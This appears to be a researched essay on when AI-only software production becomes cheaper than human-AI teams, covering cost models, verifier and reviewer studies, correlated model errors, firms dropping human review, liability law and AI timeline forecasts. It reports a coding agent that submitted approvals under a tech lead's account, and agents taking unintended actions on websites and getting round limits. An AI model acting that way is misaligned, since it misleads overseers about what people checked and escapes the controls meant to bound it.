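Cheaper tokens save little while a person still checks the agents' work, because the person's time costs more than the tokens. Removing the person saves that whole cost, but more faults may then reach users. A calculation for a single change to a program shows when removing the person saves money overall.

### The break-even point

The expected cost of a change is

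cost = *pK* + *H* + *qL*,

where *p* is the price of a million tokens, *K* is how many millions the arrangement uses, *H* is the cost of human time, *q* is the chance that a serious fault reaches users, and *L* is the loss it causes. For AI alone, *H* is zero. (Somebody still sets the goal, but that costs the same either way.) If the subscript 1 marks the team and 2 marks AI alone, then AI alone is cheaper when

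(*q*₂ − *q*₁) × *L* < *H* − *p* × (*K*₂ − *K*₁).

For AI alone to be the better choice, the extra expected loss from having no person must be smaller than the wage saved minus the cost of any extra tokens. If both arrangements use the same number of tokens, *K*₂ − *K*₁ is zero and the token price doesn't affect the comparison, because a price cut saves both the same amount.

AI working alone will probably use more tokens than a human-AI team, since reviewing agents and simulated users have to do the checking that a person would do in the team. In the invented figures below, human time costs $100, a serious fault costs $5,000, the team uses 10 million tokens and AI alone uses 40 million.

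| Arrangement | Chance of a serious fault | Expected cost at $1 per million tokens | Expected cost at $0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | 3% | $260 | $251 |
| AI alone | 6% | $340 | $304 |
| AI alone | 4.5% | $265 | $229 |

At $1 per million tokens, the extra 30 million tokens cost $30, so AI alone is cheaper only if the extra expected loss is under $70. At $0.10 they cost $3, and the limit rises to $97. A fault rate of 6% adds $150 of expected loss, so the team is cheaper at both prices. At 4.5% the extra loss is $75, so the team is cheaper at $1 but AI alone is cheaper at $0.10. At that fault rate, the two cost the same when tokens are about $0.83 per million, which is between the average prices Ramp's customers paid in March and September 2026.

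So the token price can decide a close contest, but its direct effect is small. Even free tokens would raise the limit only to $100, which is the wage. That limit lets AI alone have a fault rate 1.4 percentage points higher than the team's at $1, 1.94 points higher at $0.10 and 2 points higher if tokens are free. With the price still at $1, halving the loss from a fault, perhaps by making bad releases quicker to undo, would raise the 1.4 points to 2.8.

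The token price matters more if the AI-only process needs many tokens. If it needed 110 million instead of 40 million, the extra tokens would cost $100 at the higher price. That is as much as the whole wage, so AI alone couldn't win even if it made no more mistakes than the team. At $0.10, the extra tokens would cost $10. A factory that replaces one reviewer with thousands of simulated customers is therefore worth considering only if tokens are cheap.

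### Does trying again make software safer?

Cheap tokens could also help AI alone by letting a firm pay for more attempts and checking. At $0.10 per million tokens, the $40 that used to buy 40 million tokens buys 400 million. If the firm still spends the full $40, AI alone overtakes the team only if the extra tokens cut the AI's fault rate from 6% to about 4.2%.

The simplest use of the money is to let agents attempt each job many times and keep a result that passes the checks. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives how far this can go. If an attempt is right with probability *a*, and the checker accepts a share *t* of right attempts and a share *f* of wrong ones, then the chance that an accepted attempt is right is

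*ta* / [*ta* + *f*(1 − *a*)].

Allowing an agent more attempts means that fewer jobs go unfinished, but the work that reaches users is as faulty as before. If an agent is right 80% of the time, and a checker accepts 95% of right attempts and 20% of wrong ones, then 95% of the work that passes is right, whether the agent is allowed one attempt or a thousand.

Retrying can do harm on hard jobs. If the agent is right only 5% of the time, the same checker accepts four wrong results for every right one. A firm that keeps retrying its hardest jobs until something passes will release more faults than one that stops and hands them to an engineer.

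How much the extra attempts help therefore depends on the quality of the checker. In *SWE-World* (2026), agents made eight attempts to fix each of a set of faults in real software projects, and another model, the checker, chose among the attempts. With the best of three checkers, the share of faults fixed rose from 55.0% to 68.2%. With the other two it reached only 59.4% and 59.6%, and with one of those it stopped rising after about five attempts.

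The gain also depends on the kind of work. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), agents worked in parallel and then checked their own results. Success rose by 9 to 10 percentage points on two sets of agent tasks, Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE, with five attempts per task. It rose by only 1 to 2.4 points on three versions of SWE-bench, which consists of repairs to existing projects, with three attempts per task.

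Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes they still make are harder for a fixed set of tests to catch. Iyengar compared 17 older models on short programming exercises and found that the standard tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o.

### Diminishing returns

When a program can score every attempt reliably, more computation clearly helps, though each addition helps less. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 long tasks of this kind, such as speeding up code for graphics processors and writing computer-checked proofs. Fifty independent agents achieved 81% to 100% of the improvement that 100 did.

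Statistics explains most of the diminishing returns from extra attempts. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 attempts is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.51, and the best of 1,000 is 3.24. When token prices fall tenfold, the same budget pays for ten times as many attempts, but each tenfold increase raises the best score by less than the one before.

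Wang and colleagues divided 100 agents into ten groups of ten, let the members of each group share notes, and kept the best group's result. On average, this scored 27% higher than the best of 100 agents working separately. On the four tasks where they also tried a single group of 100, the ten small groups beat it by 8% to 30%. For the same money, groups running a small, cheap model beat GPT-5.6 Sol on four of eight tasks. So cheap tokens can make up for a weaker model where results can be scored reliably.

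Letting one agent work for longer also has limits. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) ran four coding agents for up to 100 million tokens per session on problems with no known best answer. They compared this with repeatedly starting afresh and keeping the best result. The agents improved faster than fresh starts early in a session but more slowly later, when it would have been better to stop and begin again. On one problem, the strongest human contestants kept improving for days and overtook the agents.

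Building a whole program is closer to ordinary software work than these contests are. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026), groups of agents rebuilt existing programs without seeing their code. The groups did better than single agents but cost three to seven times as much. Beyond four helpers, adding agents to write or verify code improved the results little, and the extra verifiers learned little new about the program. Adding planners continued to help, because the agents first had to discover what the original program did.

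The most direct way to make software safer with cheap tokens is to test it for longer. If a fault affects one customer in 10,000, a run of 10,000 simulated customers triggers it at least once 63% of the time. A run of 100,000 almost always triggers it, and if token prices fall to a tenth, it costs no more than the shorter run did. But no number of runs will reveal that the program breaks an unwritten rule, such as the shop's telephone rule for wholesalers.

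### Adding AI reviewers

A reviewing agent can look for faults that no test covers. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents are better suited to this work than people because they can consider the full file, the tests and the project's history together, fix the faults they find, and work equally carefully at any hour.

Measured results are weaker than that argument suggests. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) gave AI reviewers 174 past pull requests from open-source projects, each known to have introduced a defect. The best reviewers, running GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the defects and just under half of the most severe ones. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found 8%, although 78% of its comments were useful in some other way. These models are well behind those of late 2026. The projects had merged every one of these pull requests,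 so the AI reviewers were looking for defects that people had already missed.

More reviews find more faults, especially if they come from different models. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that wrote the originals found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another found 56.7%. The second model may have been the better reviewer, since the mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model.

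The table uses these catch rates to estimate how AI review could change the break-even comparison. It assumes the earlier fault rates of 6% for AI alone and 3% for the team, and the same AI reviewers for both, so the reviewers' cost cancels out.

| Share of faults the AI reviewers catch | Extra expected loss without a person | Cheaper at $1 per million tokens | Cheaper at $0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
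| None | $150 | Team | Team |
| A third | $100 | Team | Team |
| 42.7% | $86 | Team | AI alone |
| 56.7% | $65 | AI alone | AI alone |

The reviewers help both arrangements but favour AI alone. They remove the same share of faults from each, so the difference in faults shrinks while the wage stays at $100. If cheap tokens could keep buying checks that each caught a good share of the remaining faults, AI alone would eventually win for any fixed loss. This is the best argument that falling prices favour AI alone. The rates in the table are rough but plausible.

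It fails if a reviewer damages good work. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write and review solutions to 116 programming problems. The reviewer could change the code but not run it.

| Writer | Reviewer | Problems solved | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | 71.6% | $0.19 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | $0.31 |
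| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.7% | $0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 91.4% | $0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | $0.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 82.8% | $0.38 |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's work, it fixed three solutions and broke 13. An AI reviewer, like a human one, helps only if it fixes more solutions than it breaks. On these problems, a buyer would have done best to pay for the stronger model to write the code and skip the review. A reviewer that could run the code would probably have broken fewer solutions.

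### When models make the same mistake

The argument that relies on ever more checks also fails if later checks miss the same errors as earlier ones. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people independently write the same program, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by agents, using several companies' models and three programming languages. They ran each program on a million inputs and found 429 on which at least two programs failed, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

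Much of the overlap came from one geometry problem. The specification required a check of whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest one that contains them.

Combining the programs still helped. When Ron and colleagues grouped them in threes and used the majority answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. But most of that improvement came from outvoting a few very bad programs, including one that failed over 10,000 times. Voting did almost nothing to correct the common mistake. At the 95th percentile, single programs failed on 429 inputs and groups of three on 419.

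Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found much the same across 224 contest problems and 12 models. A vote among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain possible if failures were independent. When all five programs came from the same model, the vote produced only 24% of the possible gain. Failures overlapped most on unusual inputs, such as the largest values a program must accept, and ordinary tests are most likely to omit those inputs too.

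AI judges share mistakes as well. Iyengar found that a third of 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight judges. Asking nine times instead of once didn't improve the results on those problems, though on graduate-level science questions it raised them by up to 4.8 percentage points. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

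It is unclear whether the overlap will grow as models improve. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and found that the more accurate ones shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend. But both papers rely largely on questions with set answers. In the programs that Nogueira and colleagues tested, the stronger models' failures overlapped less with other models' failures, so the trend may not hold for code.

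### The team can buy cheap tokens too

So far the engineer's cost has been fixed at $100, but a team can also spend more on tokens to save the engineer's time, for example on tests and summaries that make the review quicker. Suppose the team uses 40 million tokens, as many as AI alone, and this cuts the cost of the engineer's time to $40. The token price then no longer affects the comparison, and AI alone is cheaper only if its extra expected loss is under $40. At a fault rate of 4.5%, against 3% for the team, its extra loss is $75, so the team is cheaper again, even at $0.10 per million tokens.

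The shorter review still has to catch faults well. If it let the team's fault rate rise from 3% to 4%, the team would cost $244 at the lower token price, compared with $229 for AI alone. The time saving is also uncertain, because AI review tools haven't clearly reduced reviewers' work so far.

Adding a person may also help more than adding another model, because people are likely to make different mistakes from models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three older models had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that they erred in exactly the same way. The figure between human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Neither figure compares people with models, so they only suggest that a person would notice what models miss. CentaurEval is more direct evidence that a person adds something that extra AI attempts don't, at least on tasks that agents usually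 fail.

### Three kinds of software

The loss from a serious fault varies far more between products than token prices do. The table shows how much higher the fault rate of AI alone could be before the team became cheaper, with human time still at $100 and token counts unchanged. The losses are again invented.

| Software | Loss from a serious fault | Affordable extra fault rate at $1 per million tokens | At $0.10 |
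|---|---|---|---|
| Throwaway internal tool | $200 | 35 percentage points | 48.5 points |
| Consumer app: screen layout | $500 | 14 points | 19.4 points |
| Consumer app: payments | $50,000 | 0.14 points | 0.19 points |
| Access-control software | $2 million | 0.0035 points | 0.0049 points |

For a throwaway tool, such as a script that tidies one month's sales figures, AI alone wins easily at either price. The firm wouldn't need the extra 30 million tokens, since a few failures do little harm if somebody notices them and reruns the script. But if a wrong total could lead to a bad decision, a failure could lose the firm more than $200, even if the script is used only briefly.

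A consumer app needs both agents working alone and human-AI teams. Agents alone can change the layout, because a misplaced button costs little and customers soon complain about it. For payments, the team is cheaper at a price of $1 if agents alone cause even one more serious fault per 700 changes than the team does, and a tenfold price cut raises that threshold only to about one in 500. It is sensible to choose between agents and a team for each change instead of for the whole product, provided that the system sorting the changes can detect when a layout change also affects payments.

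At the lower price, AI alone would be worthwhile for access-control software only if it caused no more than about one extra serious fault in 20,600 changes. Hardly any firm could show that its process was that safe. To be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 20,600, it would need to see around 62,000 changes without a serious fault. At the pace of OpenAI's million-line project, which had about 1,500 pull requests in five months, that would take 17 years.

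When faults are expensive, the more reliable arrangement is favoured, and that may be agents alone. Suppose a serious fault costs $2 million. If long automatic testing made agents alone safer than the team by one such fault in 10,000 changes, that would be worth $200 a change on top of the wage saved. Cheap tokens could matter most here, because it is worth spending up to $1,000 a change on tests that prevent one fault in 2,000 changes, and $1,000 buys a billion tokens at $1 per million or ten billion at $0.10. Without a published fault rate, StrongDM's customers can't tell whether its factory is safer than a team would be.

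## Will competition push people out of the process?

StrongDM's customers can compare its prices and features with a rival's, but not its rate of serious faults. If buyers judge software mainly by what they can see, competition may push people out of making it even where they still improve it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that competition will push people out across the whole economy. AI systems work without tiring and decide faster than people, and firms can copy them for the price of the computing. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect firms that keep strict human oversight to fall behind, and some to become uncompetitive. For code in particular, Monperrus, a researcher at KTH in Stockholm, argues that agents can serve every purpose of code review at lower cost, and that having agents write the code while people must review all of it is a dead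 end.

Applied to software, the argument needs four things to be true:

1. AI-only production is cheaper or faster than a team, at a quality that customers accept.
2. Customers can't see whether people were involved, or don't value it.
3. Rivals can copy the method.
4. The saving is large enough that firms without it lose ground.

If they are all true, a manager's wish to keep the engineers hardly matters, because the firm would shrink until it let them go. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios like the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, points out that those scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. The argument about software requires less, since agents only have to become good enough to make the product in question.

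### Firms that have dropped human review

The most detailed figures come from *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, by the web-hosting company Vercel. Vercel used to require a person's approval for every change to one of its largest codebases. A language model now labels each change as high or low risk, and low-risk changes can merge without human review. A person must still review changes to log-ins, payments, security and infrastructure. The average wait fell from 29 hours to 10.9, and the labelling costs about $51 a week.

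Engineers later undid none of the 671 changes that skipped review, compared with 2 of the 513 low-risk changes that somebody reviewed anyway. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show that skipping review is safer. If engineers undid unreviewed changes at the same rate of 2 in 513, there would still be about a 7% chance of seeing no reversals in 671 changes. Engineers also chose which changes to have reviewed, and may have picked the trickier ones. Finally, counting reversals leaves out faults that nobody has noticed.

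The old system was easy to beat because reviewers had approved over half of all changes without comment, and 18% in under five minutes. During the trial, one change that the model had labelled high-risk and a person had approved caused an incident.

The same pressure that removed people from some of Vercel's code review seems to have made them more useful in the rest. With fewer easy changes to read, reviewers reached the large, risky ones in 9 hours instead of 24.7. They raised security concerns in 27.2% of high-risk changes, up from 6.3%.

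Anthropic's Claude Code team also sorts changes by risk into those that need no approver, one approver or two. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, reports that the number of merged changes more than doubled between June and September, while the share that engineers had to undo fell by more than 40%. If the number exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, engineers would still have undone 20% more changes. The team wants most changes to involve at most one person, who can be the change's author.

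These firms have mostly removed the second person, who reviewed the engineer's changes. An engineer who tells an agent what to change, looks at the result and merges it is still part of a human-AI team. The figures are good evidence that mandatory review of every change is becoming less common, but much weaker evidence that AI working alone is overtaking human-AI teams. Vercel and Anthropic also sell AI tools for software development, so both gain if other firms follow them.

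Human code review can lapse even without pressure from competitors. In *Here's What Happened When I Revisited Our Code Review Experiment*, the consultancy Atomic Object describes working with a client's team that made human review optional. The team agreed to keep asking for reviewers on risky changes and to put more work into automated tests. Within a few weeks, people had stopped asking for reviewers even on risky changes, and the tests were still a low priority.

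Fewer firms have increased human involvement. HumanLayer brought people back after its automated factory failed. Amazon's case is disputed. The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that, after several outages, Amazon would require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by less experienced colleagues. Amazon denied having such a requirement (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). It said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that none involved AI-written code.

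### Can customers tell, and do they care?

Sometimes even the firm doesn't know whether a person approved a change. Pipeline Mag's *Agent Approvals Logged as the Tech Lead's* (2026), an AI-generated article, describes an audit by Adam Manji, technical lead at the financial start-up Bashi AI. When the firm required a second person's approval, a coding agent submitted all 86 approvals that Manji's account gave to his engineers' changes. Of the 263 changes merged under that rule, 71 had no other approval. Manji had kept no record of which approvals he had decided himself, so he couldn't have told a customer how many of those changes a person had checked.

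Bashi AI is one small firm, but loose review of AI-written code seems to be common. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Of these, 47% said their organisations relied on agents to review their own code, and only 14% said they had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. CodeRabbit, an AI review company, sponsored the survey.

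Business customers often ask suppliers to prove that they meet a security standard such as SOC 2. Vercel says it stayed compliant throughout its trial because these standards require a defined process for authorising, testing and approving changes, but don't specifically require one person to read another's code. If other auditors agree, customers won't be able to tell from a certificate whether anyone read the code.

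Customers may not mind if people are pushed out of making software. Roytburg reports that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told a conference in September that she would like business customers to pay only for completed work. Customers who pay for results have less reason to ask who produced them, as long as bad results are easy to recognise. A broken page layout is easy to recognise, but a security hole in access-control software can stay hidden for years, so buyers of that software have more reason to care how it was made.

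### How much would a firm lose by keeping people?

Firms can copy automatic code approval fairly easily. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) describes an open-source counterpart to RADAR, the system Meta uses to merge low-risk changes automatically. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, now uses this counterpart to let an AI reviewer approve its maintainers' changes. Any firm can also rent the same models as its rivals, and competition among providers keeps lowering the prices. Good tests and written records of a business's odd rules are much harder to copy, so a firm that has them might be able to drop its reviewers years before a rival without them.

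Once most firms have dropped human review, much of the saving should reach customers as lower prices. Suppose a software firm has sales of $100 and spends $4 of that on review. If its rivals drop review and cut their prices by $4, the firm can easily match them if its profit is $30, but not if its profit is $3. A highly profitable firm could therefore keep its reviewers for a long time if its owners allowed it.

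Speed could matter more than the $4, since a firm that releases features sooner may take customers from a slower one. Vercel and Anthropic report faster merging, but their reports don't show that either won customers from a rival by dropping review.

### Hiring and team size

If firms were replacing teams with agents on a large scale, we would expect fewer people to be working as developers. The American figures don't clearly show a decline.

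*State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) found that American companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the year to April 2026, less than half the 2022 peak of 239,000. Hiring has fallen every year since that peak. Open engineering jobs at technology companies worldwide grew 15% through 2025 but only 2.5% in the following year.

Data from the job site Indeed look better for developers. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) reports that US postings for software developers rose almost 15% after Anthropic introduced Claude Code in February 2025, while postings for all jobs fell 7%. Developer postings are still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level. Senior roles accounted for 71% of the past year's increase, and in early 2026 they made up 69.3% of all software postings, compared with about 14% of postings across the whole economy.

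Job postings are weaker evidence than payrolls, because AI may lead employers to advertise jobs they have little intention of filling. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month and found no widespread job losses up to June 2026. But since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown about 10% in the others. Their employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers had no such gap.

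The gap comes mostly from reduced hiring rather than dismissals. It remains when computer occupations are excluded, so it isn't specific to software. It shrinks after adjusting for education, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused it.

These figures fit human-AI teams in which experienced engineers direct agents that do work firms used to give to juniors. They fit AI-only production less well, because it would remove the experienced engineers too. The fall in junior hiring does resemble one prediction by Kulveit and colleagues. They expect firms to stop training people for work that AI may soon do, which would leave fewer people able to do it later and make automation harder to avoid.

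There is less evidence on the size of teams. Casado and Nagaraj (2026) report in *The 50-year-old law that governed every software company just broke* that larger AI companies bring in nearly three times as much revenue per employee as other software and technology companies. Their data are internal to Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm where Casado is a partner. Revenue per employee is also a poor measure of how many people a program needs. A firm that spends heavily on computing and little on staff will score well even if it loses money, and they mainly describe companies that build AI models.

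### Comparative advantage

Economists usually respond to the fear that machines will leave people with no work by arguing that people can be worth employing even if AI is better at everything. Their argument relies on comparative advantage, which depends on how much of one thing a worker gives up to do another. David Ricardo used the idea in 1817 to explain why countries trade.

Suppose the online shop can use one fixed block of computing capacity. The hourly figures are invented.

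| | Code changes per hour | Customer interviews per hour |
|---|---|---|
| AI, using the whole block | 12 | 4 |
| Person | 1 | 2 |

The AI is better at both interviewing and writing changes. But an interview takes the AI as long as writing three changes, and takes the person only as long as writing half a change. If the shop needs 16 interviews a day, the person can do them all in eight hours, time in which they could have written only eight changes. This saves the AI four hours, in which it can write 48 changes.

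The comparative advantage argument works only while computing capacity is scarce. If the shop can rent another four hours of computing to do the person's daily work for less than a day's wages, it will do that instead. The rental price therefore puts a ceiling on the person's pay. If computing rents for $200 an hour, the ceiling is $800 a day. If it rents for $20 an hour, the ceiling is $80 a day, or $10 an hour. Faster AI also lowers the ceiling, because it needs fewer hours of computing to replace the person. The ceiling rises if other firms bid up the price of computing, so comparative advantage could support high wages in some circumstances, but it doesn't guarantee that wages will stay at their present level.

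Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee anyone a place in making software. In the example, the person ends up talking to customers, and nobody reviews the code. With different numbers, the person's comparative advantage might be in nursing. The table also leaves out the computing time needed for the AI and the person to work together. If the AI needed more than four hours of computing to make sense of the person's interview notes, the shop would do better without the person.

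### Would people want enough extra software?

Cheaper software could also create more work for people. Total human hours equal the amount of software customers want multiplied by the human hours each piece takes. If agents cut the human hours per feature to a third, developers keep the same amount of work only when customers want three times as many features.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* projects that employment in these jobs will rise 10%, from 1.91 million in 2025 to 2.09 million in 2035, compared with 3% for all occupations. The Bureau expects growth to come from more software for AI, robots and connected devices, and from more spending on security. These are reasons to expect more software, but they don't show how many hours of human work each program will need. The flat total use of new apps also suggests that customers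 may not want three times as much software.

When AI makes software alone, people spend no time writing or reviewing features, so growth in demand can't keep reviewers busy. That growth could still provide jobs for people who figure out what customers need. Rachitsky found that openings for product managers, who decide what a product should do, grew 56% from the start of 2023, compared with 43% for engineers. Actual hiring of product managers didn't grow in the same way, though it held up better than hiring for the other main roles.

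### Who answers for code that nobody read?

A customer may want somebody to hold responsible even if a person adds nothing to the quality of the code. In its analysis of StrongDM, Stanford Law School asks who would be liable if an agent's subtle error let an intruder in: the engineers who designed the factory, the company that supplied the model, or the company that sold the product. It adds that software contracts still offer the product "as is" and limit what the seller owes, although nobody may have looked at the code.

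A confident seller could instead offer a warranty tied to its test scores. According to Stanford Law School, insurers are one obstacle because their risk-pricing models have no category for software made without human review. An insurer could respond by charging more, refusing cover or requiring a human reviewer. If enough insurers required one, keeping a person would become the cheaper choice, and competition would push companies to keep people in the process.

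Two European Union laws address part of this problem. The revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) expressly treats software as a product, and the Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) sets security rules for connected products.

| | Product Liability Directive | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | To products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
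| Main duty of the software maker | Compensate people harmed by a defective product | Assess security risks, ship without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and fix those found later |
| Who can act | Individuals who suffer harm | Public authorities, with fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover |
| Does it require a person to review code? | No | No |

Under the directive, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Whether an engineer read the code therefore doesn't by itself decide whether the maker is liable. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. This gives firms a reason to keep good records of how they tested the software, but agents can keep those records too.

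The directive also stops makers from using contracts to exclude this liability, so an "as is" clause won't defeat a claim. But only individuals can claim under the directive, for harm such as injury, damage to private property or the loss of personal data. If StrongDM's software let an intruder into a company's systems, the company couldn't use the directive to recover its own losses and would have to rely largely on its contract. So Stanford Law School's worry about contracts still applies to most business software.

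The Cyber Resilience Act requires "effective and regular tests and reviews" of a product's security, but it doesn't require a person to carry them out. Software that manages privileged access, which StrongDM makes, is in a stricter category. Its maker needs an outside assessment unless it follows recognised standards in full. Somebody also has to sign a declaration that the product meets the rules, giving their name and position. That person needs grounds for believing the declaration but doesn't need to have read any code.

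### Keeping control of the agents

Safety is another reason to keep people involved, because agents can cause harm while they work as well as through the code they write. In 2026, agents took unintended actions on real websites, and by November both Anthropic and OpenAI had restricted their models' live internet access.

A person reviewing finished code would have been too late to prevent an action on somebody else's website. Limits on what agents can reach work even when nobody is watching. People still have to set those limits, investigate when an agent gets round them, and be able to stop it. A firm running a software factory also needs people to do this, because its agents may hold passwords to live systems.

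Competition could weaken this kind of control too. If outsiders would bear much of the loss from an accident, a firm can save money by cutting oversight. Rules that apply to every competitor would prevent this better than one firm's good intentions, because no firm would lose customers by following them.

### A reviewer, a signatory and an off switch

The engineer who made the shop's reset links expire after an hour improved the product. Competition will favour keeping that engineer as long as the improvement is worth more than the wage and the delay. Once agents reliably catch such problems themselves, a firm that still pays an engineer to check for them will be worse off.

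Unlike the engineer, a director who answers for the shop's software or an operator who can shut the agents down can be useful without writing or judging code better than an agent. Customers, courts or regulators may insist on having them long after the engineer's corrections have stopped helping. They also cost much less per change than the engineer does, because one director can answer for thousands of changes and one operator can watch many agents.

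Neither job is much use if the person has no time to do it properly. According to Wang, Anthropic's main codebase received more than 30,000 changes a day in September. Reviewing each one for five minutes would take more than 300 people working eight-hour days. If a rule required only that a person approve every change, a firm could comply by having one employee approve them all without reviewing them.

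## When do forecasters expect AI alone to be ahead?

Very few people forecast when an engineer's corrections to AI's work will stop being worth the engineer's wage. The best-known forecasts are about when AI could replace the programmers at a leading AI company, which is a related but different event.

### The superhuman coder

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI company develops a "superhuman coder" in 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines this as an AI system that can do the coding tasks involved in AI research, such as programming an experiment, but need not be able to decide which experiments to run. Using 5% of its computing budget, the company could run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers. Each agent would finish the coding tasks, on average, 30 times as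 fast as the company's best engineer.

A company with 200 research engineers would therefore run 6,000 agents, together doing as much coding as 180,000 copies of its best engineer. An agent that matched the best engineer but needed 1% of the company's computing wouldn't count, because 5% of that computing would run only five of them.

### Two ways to reach a date

One method extends the trend in time horizons, the length of tasks that AI can complete. In early 2025 the best agent succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 15 minutes, and Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that this length was doubling every 4.5 months. Jurkovic's median estimate of the length AI would need to reach was 1.5 months of human work, and Lifland's was 10 years. They thought the doubling time was almost as likely to shrink by 10% with each doubling as to stay constant.

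The table applies these medians from March 2025.

| Horizon needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years (Lifland) | April 2031 | April 2028 |

The assumption that doublings speed up matters a great deal. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take only 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, so agents would reach a horizon of any length by December 2028. The actual forecasts came from simulations that also allowed for making agents cheaper and for AI speeding up its own development.

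The other method starts with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with automatic scoring, and estimates when agents will match the best people on it. It then adds time for everything that makes real work harder than these tasks. These are the median estimates, in months of progress at the 2024 pace. The FutureSearch column combines the views of two professional forecasters.

| Gap between the benchmark and real work | Lifland | FutureSearch |
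|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no ready-made tests | 6 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 14.7 |

Forecasters disagree most about vague instructions, which are also where agents building software alone are most likely to go wrong. Lifland reasoned that an agent able to finish huge projects would already have learned to cope with poor feedback. The FutureSearch forecasters thought the agent would also have to work out what dozens of people in an organisation want, including things they never state clearly and later change their minds about.

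Lifland's estimate of 6.9 months for cost and speed looks optimistic. If an agent starts out as expensive as a person, it has to become 30 times cheaper, and doing that in 6.9 months requires prices to fall about 370-fold a year. Epoch AI's estimates of the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold, but at the 5.3-fold rate that Gundlach and colleagues later found for science questions, it would take two years. However, agents may not start out that expensive. Recent ones have cost about 3% of human pay on tasks near their time horizon, which already makes them more than 30 times cheaper than a person.

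### How the dates have moved

Lifland revised both models within a month, mainly to allow for diminishing returns in software research. The trend method's median moved from August 2027 to February 2029, and the other model's moved from December 2028 to March 2030.

The project's later AI Futures Model uses a slightly easier milestone, the automated coder. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this milestone as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo generally expects faster progress than Lifland, with whom he works on the forecasts.

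| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Jurkovic | Superhuman coder | 2028 |
| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| April 2025 | Three FutureSearch forecasters | Superhuman coder | 2033 |
| Around the start of 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| Around the start of 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
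| April 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder | Mid-2030 |
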